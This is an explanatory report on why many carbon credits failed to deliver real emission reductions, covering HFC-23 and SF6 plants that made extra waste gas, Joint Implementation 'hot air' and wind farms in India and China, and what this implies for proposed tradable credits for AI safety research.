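# Carbon offset failures and what they imply for AI safety credits

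## What a credit certifies, and how often carbon credits have delivered it

A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent that somebody avoided emitting, or removed from the air, because the sale of the certificate paid for it. ("Equivalent" means that other greenhouse gases count too, converted according to how strongly they warm the planet.) The credit becomes an offset when its buyer counts it against their own emissions. Companies buy offsets to support claims such as "net zero", and governments and regulated firms buy them to meet legal targets. According to Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025), *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, the main programmes have issued credits for about 5.2 billion tonnes. Two schemes under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, issued 63 percent of these credits. They are the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which credits projects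 in developing countries, and the smaller Joint Implementation, which credited projects in countries that had their own emission targets. Four independent registries issued the rest.

A regulator could create the same kind of certificate for research that makes AI systems safer, and let an AI developer buy it instead of doing the research itself. Whether that would work depends a good deal on why carbon credits have so often failed.

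### Who does what, and what a false credit costs

A typical credit involves five parties. A developer runs the project, which might protect a forest, build a wind farm or hand out efficient stoves. A standard setter, such as Verra or the Gold Standard Foundation, writes the rules the developer uses to calculate how many tonnes the project has saved. An auditor checks the calculation. A registry, often run by the standard setter, issues the credits and records who owns them. The buyer then "retires" the credits it uses so nobody can use them again.

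Romm and colleagues point out that the incentives along this chain mostly favor overstating the carbon benefit. Few people in the chain lose anything when the estimate is too high. The developer hires and pays the auditor. Registries compete for business and earn fees on each credit they issue. Since every credit counts as one tonne whatever its quality, a buyer can make the same claim with a cheap credit as with an expensive one.

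Suppose Germany must cut its emissions by 100 million tonnes to meet a Kyoto target. It pays for a renewable power plant in Cambodia that should save 10 million tonnes, receives 10 million credits, and now has to cut only 90 million tonnes at home. If the plant replaces fossil power that Cambodia would otherwise have used, global emissions are the same as if Germany had made the whole cut itself. But if Cambodia would have built the plant anyway, Germany uses the credits to emit 10 million tonnes more with no additional reduction in Cambodia. Total emissions end up 10 million tonnes higher than if the two countries had never traded.

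The damage a worthless credit does depends on what the buyer would have done without it. If the buyer has a binding target, as Germany did, the credit does direct damage because it replaces something the buyer would have had to do. A company that buys offsets voluntarily might otherwise have done nothing, in which case a worthless credit wastes its money and misleads its customers but adds no emissions.

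### How a credit can be wrong

When a landowner sells credits for leaving her trees standing, her project has *additionality* if she would have cut them down without the revenue. What she would have done without it is the *counterfactual*, which people can estimate but never observe. Every scheme therefore needs a *baseline*, the assumed level of emissions without credits. If she would have felled half the trees but the baseline is based on her felling all of them, her project is additional but earns twice the credits it should. This is *over-crediting*, which means issuing more credits than the activity's real effect justifies.

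*Leakage* is harm that moves elsewhere because of the credited activity. The landowner may log another of her plots, or timber companies may buy from her neighbour, since her decision doesn't reduce demand for timber. *Permanence* is the condition that the gain is not later reversed, as it would be if the forest burned. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted by burning fuel stays in the air for centuries, so a forest that stands for twenty years is a poor offset for it. *Double counting* happens when two parties claim the same tonne, for instance when the landowner's government counts it towards its national target and the airline that bought her credit also claims it.

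The subtlest problem is *adverse selection*, in which a voluntary scheme tends to attract participants who already beat the baseline and need not change anything. Suppose a scheme sets the baseline at a region's average rate of logging. Owners who never meant to log much can join, carry on as before and collect credits. Owners who meant to log heavily stay out, because joining would cost them timber income. The credits can then be worthless even if the regional average is accurate, because the owners who join would have logged less than average anyway. Adverse selection can persist even when regulators monitor the technical side of a project almost perfectly, according to an analysis of Chinese manufacturers in the CDM cited by Romm and colleagues. A regulator that can meter a factory's emissions still cannot know all the owner's reasons for investing.

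### Fixed caps and estimated baselines

Much carbon trading doesn't depend on a counterfactual. Under cap-and-trade, a government caps total emissions, hands out or sells that many allowances, and requires each firm to surrender one allowance for every tonne it emits. If two firms hold 100 allowances each, one can emit 90 tonnes and sell its ten spare allowances to the other, which can then emit 110. The total is still 200. To enforce the cap, the regulator has to measure what each firm emitted, but doesn't have to estimate what the seller would have emitted otherwise.

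Crediting against a baseline has no such fixed total. If the landowner, who is outside the cap, sells ten credits to the same two firms, they may emit 210 tonnes between them. That does no harm if she really avoided ten tonnes, but the only evidence that she did is the estimated baseline.

Some programmes combine a cap on emissions with offsets. In California, regulated companies must surrender state-issued allowances or carbon offsets equal to their emissions (Chay 2025, for the research group CarbonPlan). According to Romm and colleagues, they may use offsets for up to 6 percent of their obligation from 2026 to 2030. If an offset doesn't represent a real reduction, it allows emissions above the cap without a matching cut elsewhere. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of reviews, draws a sharp contrast between the evidence on carbon pricing and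 the literature on voluntary offsets, where strong critiques of integrity and effectiveness dominate.

### The offset achievement ratio

The most systematic attempt to measure the damage is by Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, which appeared in the journal *Nature Communications*. They defined an "offset achievement ratio", the share of issued credits that independent studies find to be backed by real reductions:

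ratio = A × I / C, where I = B − (P + L)

C is the number of credits issued. I is the reduction the project achieved, in tonnes. It equals baseline emissions B minus the project's own emissions P and any leakage L. A, the additionality factor, is the fraction of that reduction that depended on credit revenue.

Suppose a developer claims that emissions would have been 120 tonnes without its project and are 20 tonnes with it. The scheme assumes no leakage and issues 100 credits. A research team later compares the site with similar sites outside the scheme and concludes that the true baseline was 45 tonnes. The real reduction is then 45 − 20 = 25 tonnes, and if the project was fully additional, the ratio of real reductions to credits issued is 25 percent. The developer overstated the baseline by a factor of 2.7 but received four times as many credits as it should have, because the full 75-tonne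 error is added to the difference between baseline and project emissions. With 5 tonnes of leakage, the ratio drops to 20 percent. If only half of the reduction also depended on credit revenue, the ratio falls to 10 percent.

To fill in the formula, Probst and colleagues searched the academic literature and kept 65 studies. Fourteen of these evaluated a total of 2,346 real crediting projects, counting a project twice if two studies evaluated it. The other 51 looked at similar projects that never sold credits, and the team used them only to help explain the results. Each study needed a credible comparison, such as a randomised trial, a control group of similar land or households, the project's own history, or values from the scientific literature. Only nine of the 65 were randomised trials. The team then averaged the project ratios within each project type, giving more weight to projects that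 had issued more credits.

The project types and rules that these studies cover had produced 972 million credits, of which 812 million probably represent no real reduction. That leaves about one in six backed by real reductions. The paper puts this share at "less than 16%", but its own totals give 16.5 percent. If Germany had bought 10 million credits of that average quality, global emissions would have been more than 8 million tonnes higher than with no trade.

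The average hides a wide spread:

| Project type | Projects behind the estimate | Achievement ratio | What the estimate leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power, China | 1,494 | 0% (no statistically significant effect) | Size of the reductions |
| Improved forest management, United States | 106 | 0% (no statistically significant effect) | Leakage |
| Efficient cookstoves | 52 | 10.8% | Mostly additionality and leakage |
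| Destruction of SF6, an industrial waste gas | 2 | 16.4% | Leakage |
| Avoided deforestation | 48 | 24.7% | Developers' figures for carbon per hectare |
| Destruction of HFC-23, another waste gas | A handful | 68.3% | Leakage |

Much of the spread depends on whether anyone would have done the work without credits. A wind farm earns most of its money from electricity, so a company's decision to build one seldom depends on credits. Destroying a waste gas normally earns nothing, so credits can pay for work that otherwise wouldn't be funded. Those projects were over-credited for a different reason, which was that factories could earn more by producing more gas to destroy. In a 2024 statement from his university, TUM, Toetzke argued that credits can be a worthwhile investment in projects that are difficult to finance in any other way. He added that limiting credits to such projects would raise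 the price of credits and so push companies to cut more of their own emissions.

### How far to trust the one-in-six figure

The estimate covers 19 percent of the credits that the main programmes have issued. The team found no qualifying study of credits from solar power, hydropower, landfill gas or tree planting. Researchers did not choose the project types at random, and may well have started with those that looked doubtful. The one-in-six figure therefore applies to the studied fifth of the market and should not be extrapolated to the rest. Some evidence suggests that the problem is wider. A 2016 analysis for the European Commission, which Romm and colleagues cite, judged that 85 percent of the CDM projects it covered had a low likelihood of delivering reductions that were additional and not overestimated, and that 2 percent had a high likelihood.

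The evidence within the studied fifth is uneven. Four of the fourteen studies did not fit the formula, so Probst and colleagues discussed them only in words. For wind power and forest management, the team entered a ratio of zero because the studies found no statistically significant effect, which does not prove there was none. Those two types, together with avoided deforestation, account for 722 million of the 812 million missing tonnes, so a modest real effect from wind power or forest management would change the total. Members of the review team also wrote several of the studies under review, including work on deforestation, cookstoves and waste gases, so they knew the material well but were not neutral.

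The true figure is probably lower still, because the ratio leaves out permanence and double counting, and few of the underlying studies measured leakage. The team calls the 812 million a lower bound, partly for these reasons and partly because other project types also have quality problems. The broad finding looks secure for the credits studied. For the average to reach even half, another 326 million tonnes would have to be real, which would mean that several research teams using different methods had all made large errors in the same direction.

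The formula covers one project at a time, so it leaves out effects on the wider economy. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (Globus-Harris and Karney, 2026) models a whole economy in which payments for offsets shift prices and production everywhere. With plausible values for the United States, offsets usually cut total emissions by less than the credited amount, even when every project is additional, and in some conditions total emissions rise. Credits can also understate the reduction. For example, the owner of a wind farm that would have existed anyway might respond to a higher credit price by shortening maintenance and generating more power, a gain that project-level accounting leaves out. These results come from a model, not measurements, but they mean a project can pass every test of additionality and still not cut emissions by the credited amount.

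### From tonnes to research

In October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit in Britain, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The group included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), addresses work such as making AI systems honest, understanding how they reach their outputs, and testing them for dangerous capabilities. It cites estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are on safety. The call had no legal force and did not mention tradable credits, but the idea of a fixed share is still discussed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists it alongside OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the computing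 power it had then secured, and a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project for a minimum share of computing power for safety research.

A developer held to such a share would find it expensive because, as Gan points out, safety research uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers or develop stronger models. The developer would have good reason to look for someone who could do the research more cheaply. It could do this by buying AI safety credits, each certifying a unit of safety research done by someone else, and counting them towards its own obligation. No market in such credits appears to exist yet. The closest proposals are for tax credits and for schemes like the one in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which would use a market to reward efficiency in AI systems, not safety. Suppose a developer owes 30 units of safety research, does 20 itself and buys ten credits from a university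 laboratory. If the laboratory would have done that work anyway, the world ends up with ten fewer units of safety research than if the two had not traded, just as with Germany and Cambodia. The seller could also be a rival developer that owes 30 units, does 40 and sells the extra ten as *surplus credits*, which it earns whether or not the obligation caused it to do the extra research. If the rival always meant to do 40, the two firms would have done 70 units in total without the trade, but they do only 60 with it.

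## Industrial gas plants that made more waste gas in order to destroy it

Projects that destroy the waste gas HFC-23 had the highest achievement ratio of any type that Probst and colleagues measured. But some of the companies running them made extra gas to destroy, and so earned credits for reductions that never happened. Russia's government lost almost nothing by letting companies there do this.

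### What a tonne of HFC-23 was worth

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a coolant for refrigerators and air conditioners that is also a raw material for the non-stick plastic PTFE. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that a plant typically generates 1.5 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Operators can lower this rate by running the process more carefully, which also yields more HCFC-22, or they can capture the gas and burn it. Most plants in industrialised countries have incinerators, but where no law or agreement requires one, operators usually vent the gas into the air.

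Under the Kyoto accounting rules for 2008 to 2012, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a company that destroyed a tonne could earn 11,700 credits. River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce* reports that buyers would pay around $140,000 for those credits, about 70 times the cost of incinerating the gas. That is about $12 a credit, against a cost of about 17 cents. The margin was wider in 2008, when CDM credits peaked above €24, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

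Here is what those figures mean for an imaginary plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and burns all its HFC-23:

| | Waste rate of 2% | Waste rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 generated and burned | 200 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
| Credits earned | 2.34 million | 3.51 million |
| Income from credits | $28 million | $42 million |
| Cost of incineration | $0.4 million | $0.6 million |

If the operator lets its waste rate rise by one percentage point, it earns another $14 million and spends another $200,000 on incineration. It also loses a little HCFC-22, but that matters much less. *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (Carbon Market Watch, 2010) put the profits from credits at up to five times those from selling HCFC-22. An operator could therefore also gain by making HCFC-22 that it would not otherwise have made.

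In 2006 the New York Times reported that a planned incinerator in the Chinese city of Quzhou would cost $5 million to build and earn about $500 million in credits, according to SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction*.

### Less waste when waste stopped paying

Nineteen HFC-23 projects in developing countries earned more than 540 million credits under the CDM, about a third of all the credits it had issued when Carbon Pulse reported the figure. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used the projects' own data to check whether the reductions were real. The most telling evidence came from two plants that generated significantly less HFC-23 in periods when the CDM's rules kept them from claiming credits. Their higher waste rates at other times were therefore not technically necessary.

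The CDM had safeguards, which Calel (2011), in a comment on Schneider's article, described as basic and aimed mainly at setting a realistic baseline. One of them limited how much of a plant's HCFC-22 output could count towards credits, but some plants may have treated that limit as a target. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigned against the credits, reported that output at several plants matched the eligible amount each year, whereas before crediting it had been lower or more variable (EIA, 2010). A company that was simply following demand for refrigerant would be unlikely to hit its limit year after year.

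Carbon Market Watch, then called CDM Watch, formally asked the CDM's board to change the method for calculating HFC-23 credits. The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, publicly defended the method. A United Nations panel investigated and confirmed major loopholes, and the board suspended the method in 2010, as Carbon Market Watch (2011) recounts. Schneider had proposed that the CDM set the baseline at a low waste rate, whatever the plant's actual rate, so that extra waste earned nothing. The board revised the method, but most plants never used the new version because they had stopped issuing credits after demand dried up.

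Demand fell partly because Europe closed its market to the credits. The EU's emissions trading system, a cap-and-trade programme for power stations and heavy industry, was the largest market for such credits. In June 2011 the European Commission adopted a regulation that banned the use of HFC-23 credits in the system from 2013. The ban was a blunter remedy than a new baseline because it shut out sound HFC-23 credits along with bad ones. Companies could also keep using the credits for more than a year after the regulation was adopted.

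The overall harm done by the CDM plants is disputed. Carbon Pulse reported an economic analysis that found some plants had raised production between 2001 and 2004, the years that set their baselines, and so later received too many credits. Other plants received too few, and the two errors may have roughly cancelled out. This finding is consistent with Schneider's evidence that operators responded to the payments, but it is a good reason not to apply the 68.3 percent achievement ratio to the whole CDM portfolio. Probst and colleagues could use only two of the 19 CDM projects for that estimate, along with plants in Russia, where operators had dropped the limits that might have led to under-crediting.

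### What happened in Russia without the safeguards

Two Russian chemical plants, KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region and HaloPolymer in Perm, made HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas for electrical equipment. Some SF6 escapes as waste during production, and a company could earn 23,900 credits for each tonne of it destroyed. By April 2014 the two plants had earned 54 million credits under Joint Implementation, the other Kyoto scheme.

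Two of the three projects at these plants began with the CDM's method and its safeguards. In June 2011, the same month as the European ban, the companies switched to a calculation without the safeguards and backdated it to January 2010. Credits were still selling for more than €10 each. Both plants abruptly began to generate more waste HFC-23 and SF6, and according to Kollmuss and colleagues, the amounts exceeded anything in the plants' earlier records or forecasts. The third project, which covered SF6 at Perm, never had safeguards.

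At Perm, waste SF6 had been equal to 2 percent of the plant's useful SF6 output. Between 2008 and 2010 it was 16.9 percent, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, which reported research by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss. The plants' output of useful products did not grow to match. Probst and colleagues, drawing on the same research, note that SF6 waste reached 85 times the default value set by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate.

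The figure of 85 depends on the choice of IPCC default. The IPCC assumes waste of 0.2 percent in countries where most customers don't need highly purified gas, and Perm's 16.9 percent is about 85 times that. For countries that mainly supply users such as semiconductor makers, the IPCC assumes 8 percent, and Perm's rate was about twice that. But most of that 8 percent is gas that companies lose when they handle returned cylinders, so it is a poor guide to waste from production. The plant's own earlier rate is a better baseline, and waste rose to about eight times that level.

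Russia's national emissions inventory supports the same conclusion. It recorded SF6 emissions of between 28 and 53 tonnes a year from 2000 to 2007, before the projects began to earn credits. The projects then claimed to prevent between 93 and 199 tonnes a year. Unless the inventory was badly wrong, the two plants claimed to remove more SF6 than the whole country had been emitting.

Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the Russian plants received between 28 and 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 percent of all the credits they earned while no safeguards applied. Independent auditors did not prevent this. One auditing firm confirmed that the plants had already been burning some of their HFC-23 before the projects began, as the original project documents stated. A second firm confirmed the revised documents, which stated that the plants had burned none. The second firm also let through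 monitoring data in which a plant had burned more HFC-23 than it generated.

This evidence does not prove intent. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Kollmuss said researchers could not prove fraud, only point to the facts. The companies did not respond to questions from the journal *Nature*. But the timing is hard to explain without intent. Waste rose in Russia just when extra waste began to earn credits, and it fell at the two CDM plants when waste stopped earning them. Ageing equipment or a change in customers would not make waste rise and fall with the crediting rules.

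### Why the additionality test missed the problem

These projects passed the additionality test easily, because destroying a waste gas normally earns nothing except credits. The design document for the SF6 project at Perm, which UNFCCC (2011), the United Nations climate secretariat, published, states that the project has no other source of income. For the same reason the CDM treated HFC-23 destruction as automatically additional, as long as it went beyond anything the host country's regulations required. (This condition could create a perverse incentive of its own, since a government that banned venting would cost its factories their credits.)

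The test is whether the operator would have destroyed the gas without being paid, and it doesn't account for how much gas there would have been to destroy. Suppose the imaginary plant from the table would have run at a waste rate of 2 percent without credits and vented 200 tonnes of HFC-23. With credits, it runs at 3 percent and burns all 300 tonnes. The project is fully additional and prevents 200 tonnes of emissions, but it earns credits for 300. In the formula for the achievement ratio, A is 1, I is 2.34 million tonnes and C is 3.51 million credits, which gives 67 percent.

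The payments had led plants to produce more waste gas. A baseline based on a plant's current waste will include waste that exists only because of the scheme, however accurately the operator measures it. The same could happen wherever a buyer pays per unit of harm removed and the seller controls how much harm there is, such as if a credit scheme paid AI developers for each safety flaw they fixed in their own models.

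The plant burns the extra 100 tonnes of gas, so they do no direct damage. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the damage comes later, when buyers use the plant's 1.17 million excess credits instead of cutting their own emissions. Making more HCFC-22 to generate more HFC-23 can also do direct harm, because HCFC-22 is itself a greenhouse gas, 1,810 times as potent as carbon dioxide.

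Nitric acid plants show that this kind of project can work. They give off nitrous oxide, another greenhouse gas that companies have no commercial reason to destroy. In most of Western Europe, Joint Implementation projects earned credits against a fixed benchmark of 1.4 to 2.5 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid, based on European regulations. An operator that let its emissions rise above the benchmark gained nothing. Of the six largest project types under Joint Implementation, this was the only one that Kollmuss and colleagues rated as having high integrity overall. A benchmark per tonne of product would still reward a company for making more product, so it is safest where the credits are worth little compared with the product, whereas HCFC-22 credits were worth a lot compared with the HCFC-22.

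### Joint Implementation and "hot air"

In theory, Joint Implementation had a protection against worthless credits that the CDM lacked, because its host countries had emission caps. The Kyoto Protocol gave each of them a fixed number of emission rights, one per tonne, and a government had to give up one right for every credit it issued.

Kollmuss and colleagues give the example of a country that holds 10,000 emission rights and would emit 12,000 tonnes if it did nothing, so it has to cut 2,000 tonnes. It then issues 1,000 credits to projects on its territory and sells them abroad, which leaves it with 9,000 rights. If the projects really cut 1,000 tonnes, the country still has to cut 2,000 tonnes elsewhere. If they cut nothing, it has to cut 3,000. Total emissions are the same either way, because the host country makes up for the worthless credits with extra cuts of its own. Its government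 therefore has a good reason to check the projects.

Now suppose the country would emit only 6,000 tonnes, leaving it with 4,000 more rights than it needs. It can give up 1,000 of them for worthless credits and still meet its target without cutting emissions, while the buyer emits 1,000 tonnes more. The surplus removes both the protection against worthless credits and the government's reason to check them.

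The Kyoto Protocol let Russia emit as much as it had in 1990, but Soviet industry had since collapsed, and Russian emissions were already 39 percent below that level when the country signed. Over the first Kyoto period, from 2008 to 2012, Russia built up a surplus of about 5.7 billion emission rights, and Ukraine more than 2.5 billion. Critics call such rights "hot air" because they didn't come from any effort to reduce emissions.

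A government with surplus emission rights, or "hot air", could in principle sell them directly, but less than 4 percent of the surplus across all countries was sold. Some governments were reluctant to buy rights from countries with an obvious surplus, and companies in the EU's trading system could use Joint Implementation credits but not the rights themselves. Turning spare rights into credits therefore made them easier to sell. There was also little point in saving the rights for later, because Russia did not join the second Kyoto period and new rules made it unlikely that Ukraine could use its surplus there.

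The United Nations could do little about this. A host country that met some basic reporting requirements could approve projects and issue credits under its own rules, without international oversight. Countries issued 97 percent of Joint Implementation credits this way. An official at the Ukrainian agency in charge told Kollmuss and colleagues that the agency "did not make a big issue of additionality".

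### How much Joint Implementation added to emissions

Kollmuss and colleagues drew a random sample of 60 projects, chosen to reflect the mix of countries and project types, and judged from public documents whether each would have gone ahead without credits. They found the claim of additionality implausible for projects that had received 73 percent of the sample's credits, and questionable for projects that had received another 12 percent. Countries with a large expected surplus had issued about 95 percent of all Joint Implementation credits. The team concluded that the scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. This is consistent with a rough calculation, since three-quarters of 872 million credits, times 95 percent, is about 620 million. Companies in the EU's trading system had used more than 560 million of the credits, which may have undermined the system's target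 by about 400 million tonnes.

Waste gases were only a small part of this. The largest project type, with 26 percent of all credits, was meant to prevent fires in Ukrainian heaps of coal waste, mostly by extracting the remaining coal. Almost all had been running for at least four years before Ukraine registered them in 2012. Together, their baselines implied that they had produced around 30 percent of Ukraine's coal, which Kollmuss and colleagues considered highly unrealistic. Vladyslav Zhezherin, one of the three researchers, said in Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* that such projects were clearly not motivated by carbon credits.

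Ukraine published most of its project documents in both Ukrainian and English, so secrecy was not the main problem there. The documents contained implausible claims, but the people with the power to reject them had little reason to do so.

The weak credits also drove out better ones. The price of a Joint Implementation credit fell from more than €12 in 2010 to less than €0.10 in early 2013, partly because Ukraine and Russia had issued so many. Projects that depended on credit income, such as capturing gas from landfills, were no longer viable, while those that would have gone ahead anyway could continue at any price. Slow and unpredictable approval in Russia had a similar effect, because only developers that didn't need the credits could risk waiting years for a decision.

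The 600 million tonnes is a rough estimate. The team acknowledged that its judgments about additionality were subjective, and it relied on incomplete documents. It also assumed that, without the scheme, buyers would have cut their own emissions and the surplus rights would have gone unused. If governments had instead bought those rights directly to meet their targets, emissions would have been just as high without any Joint Implementation projects. The estimate is firmer for companies in the EU's trading system, because they were not allowed to use the surplus rights.

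A large surplus removes a government's reason to reject bad projects, but it doesn't force the government to approve them. Germany had no large surplus, and Kollmuss and colleagues rated the integrity of 97 percent of its credits as high. Poland did have a large surplus, but 70 percent of its credits still came from projects with high integrity because of four nitric acid plants.

Researchers commenting on the Russian findings in Scientific American drew different lessons. Schneider argued for ambitious national targets, because a country with such a target has to make up the difference if it gives away worthless credits. Michael Wara, a legal scholar at Stanford who had studied the CDM, thought it might be time to give up on carbon markets. Schneider's remedy follows from the arithmetic of the caps, but it is hard to guarantee in advance that a target will stay ambitious. As he and his co-authors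 point out, a target that looks ambitious when adopted can become easy to meet after a recession or a change in technology, leaving the country with spare emission rights again.

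## Wind farms in India and China that would have been built anyway

Unlike an HFC-23 incinerator, a wind farm has something to sell besides credits, and its electricity may well pay for it. The CDM therefore had to separate the farms that depended on credits from the ones that didn't. A lot rested on this, because wind and hydropower projects account for about half of all CDM credits, according to Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*

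### How a developer showed that it needed credits

The developer of a wind farm first listed the realistic alternatives, including not building the farm. The developer then had to show, through an investment or barrier analysis, that the farm would not have gone ahead without credits. Finally, the farm had to pass a common-practice check.

For an investment analysis, the developer calculated the farm's internal rate of return, which is roughly the interest rate the farm pays on the money invested in it. If a farm costs F to build and earns N a year after running costs for T years, its return is the rate r at which

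F = N/(1 + r) + N/(1 + r)² + … + N/(1 + r)^T

The farm passed if r was below a benchmark without credits and above it with them. Chan and Joern Huenteler report, in a chapter of *Essays on Energy Technology Innovation Policy* (Chan 2015), that nearly all Chinese wind projects used a benchmark of 8 percent.

Suppose a farm costs $100 million, will run for 20 years and has running costs of $2 million a year. The developer privately expects to sell $12.5 million of electricity a year, and credits would bring in another $1.5 million. Here is what happens if it submits a forecast with 5 percent less output:

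| Forecast | Electricity sales per year | Return without credits | Return with credits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer expects | $12.5 million | 8.4% | 10.3% | Not additional |
| 5 percent less output | $11.9 million | 7.6% | 9.4% | Additional |

An auditor could hardly prove the lower forecast wrong, since the developer chose the site and measured the wind there. A low forecast could even look prudent. One auditing firm reportedly advised Indian developers to be conservative about how many credits they would earn, because the CDM's board might reject projects that fell short. But credits depend on output, so a cautious forecast of credits also implies lower electricity sales, which makes the farm look less profitable.

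The benchmark was no easier to check. It should have been the lowest return that this developer would accept, and a developer willing to settle for 7 percent would have built the farm on either forecast. China's 8 percent benchmark came from interim rules on retrofitting electrical equipment, which the State Power Corporation published in 2002, around the time of its breakup. Chan found that most developers reported returns of 5 to 7 percent without credits and more than 8 percent with them. That pattern shows that the reported returns closely followed the rule, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because a farm that reported a return above the benchmark without credits could not have qualified.

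Governments could also affect the result, because a lower electricity price makes a farm look more dependent on credits. In 2009 the CDM's board questioned whether Chinese wind projects were additional, amid concern that China might be setting prices so that they would pass (Morse and He 2010). The Chinese government publicly attacked the United Nations' oversight of the market. *Lessons from controversy (1)* (He and Morse) argues that the board's refusal of a group of wind farms exposed structural failures in the CDM, and that the additionality test was unworkable in China's power sector because returns there depended so heavily on regulation.

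In a barrier analysis, the developer argued that something other than low profits would stop the project, such as banks' reluctance to lend or a shortage of trained engineers. The developer also had to show that the same barrier would not stop at least one of the alternatives. This kind of analysis relied even more on the developer's word, because almost every large project meets obstacles, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular obstacle would have stopped the project or whether credits overcame it.

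The common-practice check used more public evidence. If similar projects already operated in the region, the developer had to explain how its own was essentially different. However, the check did not count other CDM projects, so wind power could look rare during a boom in a country where most new wind farms earned credits.

### Indian farms with less promising neighbours

Calel and colleagues found a way to identify wind farms that didn't need credits, and it didn't require estimating returns. Economists call a project infra-marginal if it is profitable enough to go ahead without a subsidy. The team looked for "blatantly infra-marginal projects", meaning farms that earned credits even though somebody had built a farm less attractive to investors without credits.

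A credited farm met the definition if an uncredited farm from the same state and year was no larger, no windier and no closer to a grid connection. Farms in the same state and year sold power at the same price and paid the same taxes. Larger ones cost less per megawatt because some planning costs are fixed. If V is what a farm is worth to its developer without credits, and R is the least that a developer will accept, then

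V (credited farm) ≥ V (uncredited farm) ≥ R

The second part must hold because somebody built the uncredited farm. The credited farm was at least as attractive, so it would have been built without credits too.

In 2011, a developer completed a 91.8-megawatt wind farm with CDM support at Jangi, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits that same year at Surajbari, ten miles away. The Surajbari site offered about 5 percent less power per megawatt of capacity and was three miles farther from the nearest substation. If Surajbari was worth building without credits, Jangi should have been too.

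The team's data covered 1,346 Indian wind farms from 1992 to 2013, of which 476 had registered with the CDM. The team classified 257 of these, or 54 percent, as blatantly infra-marginal, meaning they would clearly have been built anyway. These farms accounted for 52 percent of the credits, or about 27 million. If buyers used all of these credits to emit more, global emissions rose by about 27 million tonnes.

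This is a lower bound because the method counts only the obvious cases. If a credited farm is larger and windier than every uncredited farm in its state but half a mile further from the grid, it isn't counted, even if it would have been very profitable. Credited farms are also left out if nobody built an uncredited farm in their state that year. The team also chose a setting that should have favored the CDM. According to earlier assessments, high upfront costs were the main obstacle to Indian wind power, and credits were expected to help.

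The main reason for doubt is that the method relies mostly on size. A large farm may produce cheaper power, but its developer has to raise far more money and might need the promise of credits to do so. When the team compared only farms of almost equal size, the blatant share fell from 54 to 10 percent, although closer matching also leaves fewer farms to compare.

Calel and colleagues found evidence that large farms in good locations did not often have hidden problems. They couldn't link around 200 successful CDM applications to any wind farm, possibly because developers had abandoned the projects as unprofitable. If hidden problems were common, many of these projects should have looked blatantly infra-marginal on paper, but only 6.8 percent did. The team also calculated how many credits were wasted if each developer would otherwise have built a farm only as large as the next-largest inferior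 one built without credits. Even then, 8.3 million credits, about 16 percent of the total, went to capacity that would have been built anyway. The 52 percent figure is a lower bound only if larger farms were more attractive to build, so 16 percent is a safer minimum for anyone who doubts that.

The team extrapolated its main result to the whole CDM and estimated 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions. This estimate deserves much less weight than the main result because it applies a finding about Indian wind farms to projects as different as waste-gas destruction. It also relies on a forecast of 10.65 billion CDM credits by 2030, whereas the two Kyoto schemes together had issued about 3.3 billion when Probst and colleagues counted them.

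### Why a lottery would have done better

Calel and colleagues also simulated giving credits to Indian wind farms by lottery. In 99.6 percent of draws, fewer credits went to blatantly infra-marginal farms than under the CDM. A merely ineffective selection process should have done about as well as chance, so something biased the CDM towards farms that didn't need help.

One likely cause was India's own approval process. The national authority judged projects by their contribution to the country's development, which favored large farms in windy places, the ones most likely to be profitable without credits. According to leaked diplomatic cables, one of the authority's officials, who was then chairing the CDM's executive board, publicly admitted that the authority took the developer "at his word" on additionality.

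Later checks did little to correct this. The developers' auditors endorsed almost every application that a host country had approved. The board then approved more than 95 percent of the requests it received. It had to rule on an average of about five a day, and nearly 15 a day in the last year of the first Kyoto period, with little independent information about any of them.

### China's credited and uncredited farms

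China produced 63 percent of the CDM's wind credits, but Calel and colleagues could not study it because they found no Chinese wind farms without CDM support. Chan and Huenteler did find some, by matching a commercial database of Chinese wind turbines by hand with the United Nations' project records. About 80 percent of the capacity that developers installed from 2003 to 2012 had CDM support. The other 16.5 gigawatts, worth roughly $21 billion, did not. (Earlier estimates of the CDM's share ranged from 32 to 88 percent, partly because the United Nations recorded when developers planned to finish their farms, not when they did.)

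If the CDM had made otherwise unprofitable farms worth building, the credited farms should have been worse investments than the uncredited ones. Huenteler and Chan (2016) modelled each farm's return to test this. In *The Additionality of Carbon Offsets in the Chinese Wind Sector*, they report that the average and spread of returns were strikingly similar for the two groups. More than half of the credited farms also closely matched an uncredited farm on the characteristics they could observe.

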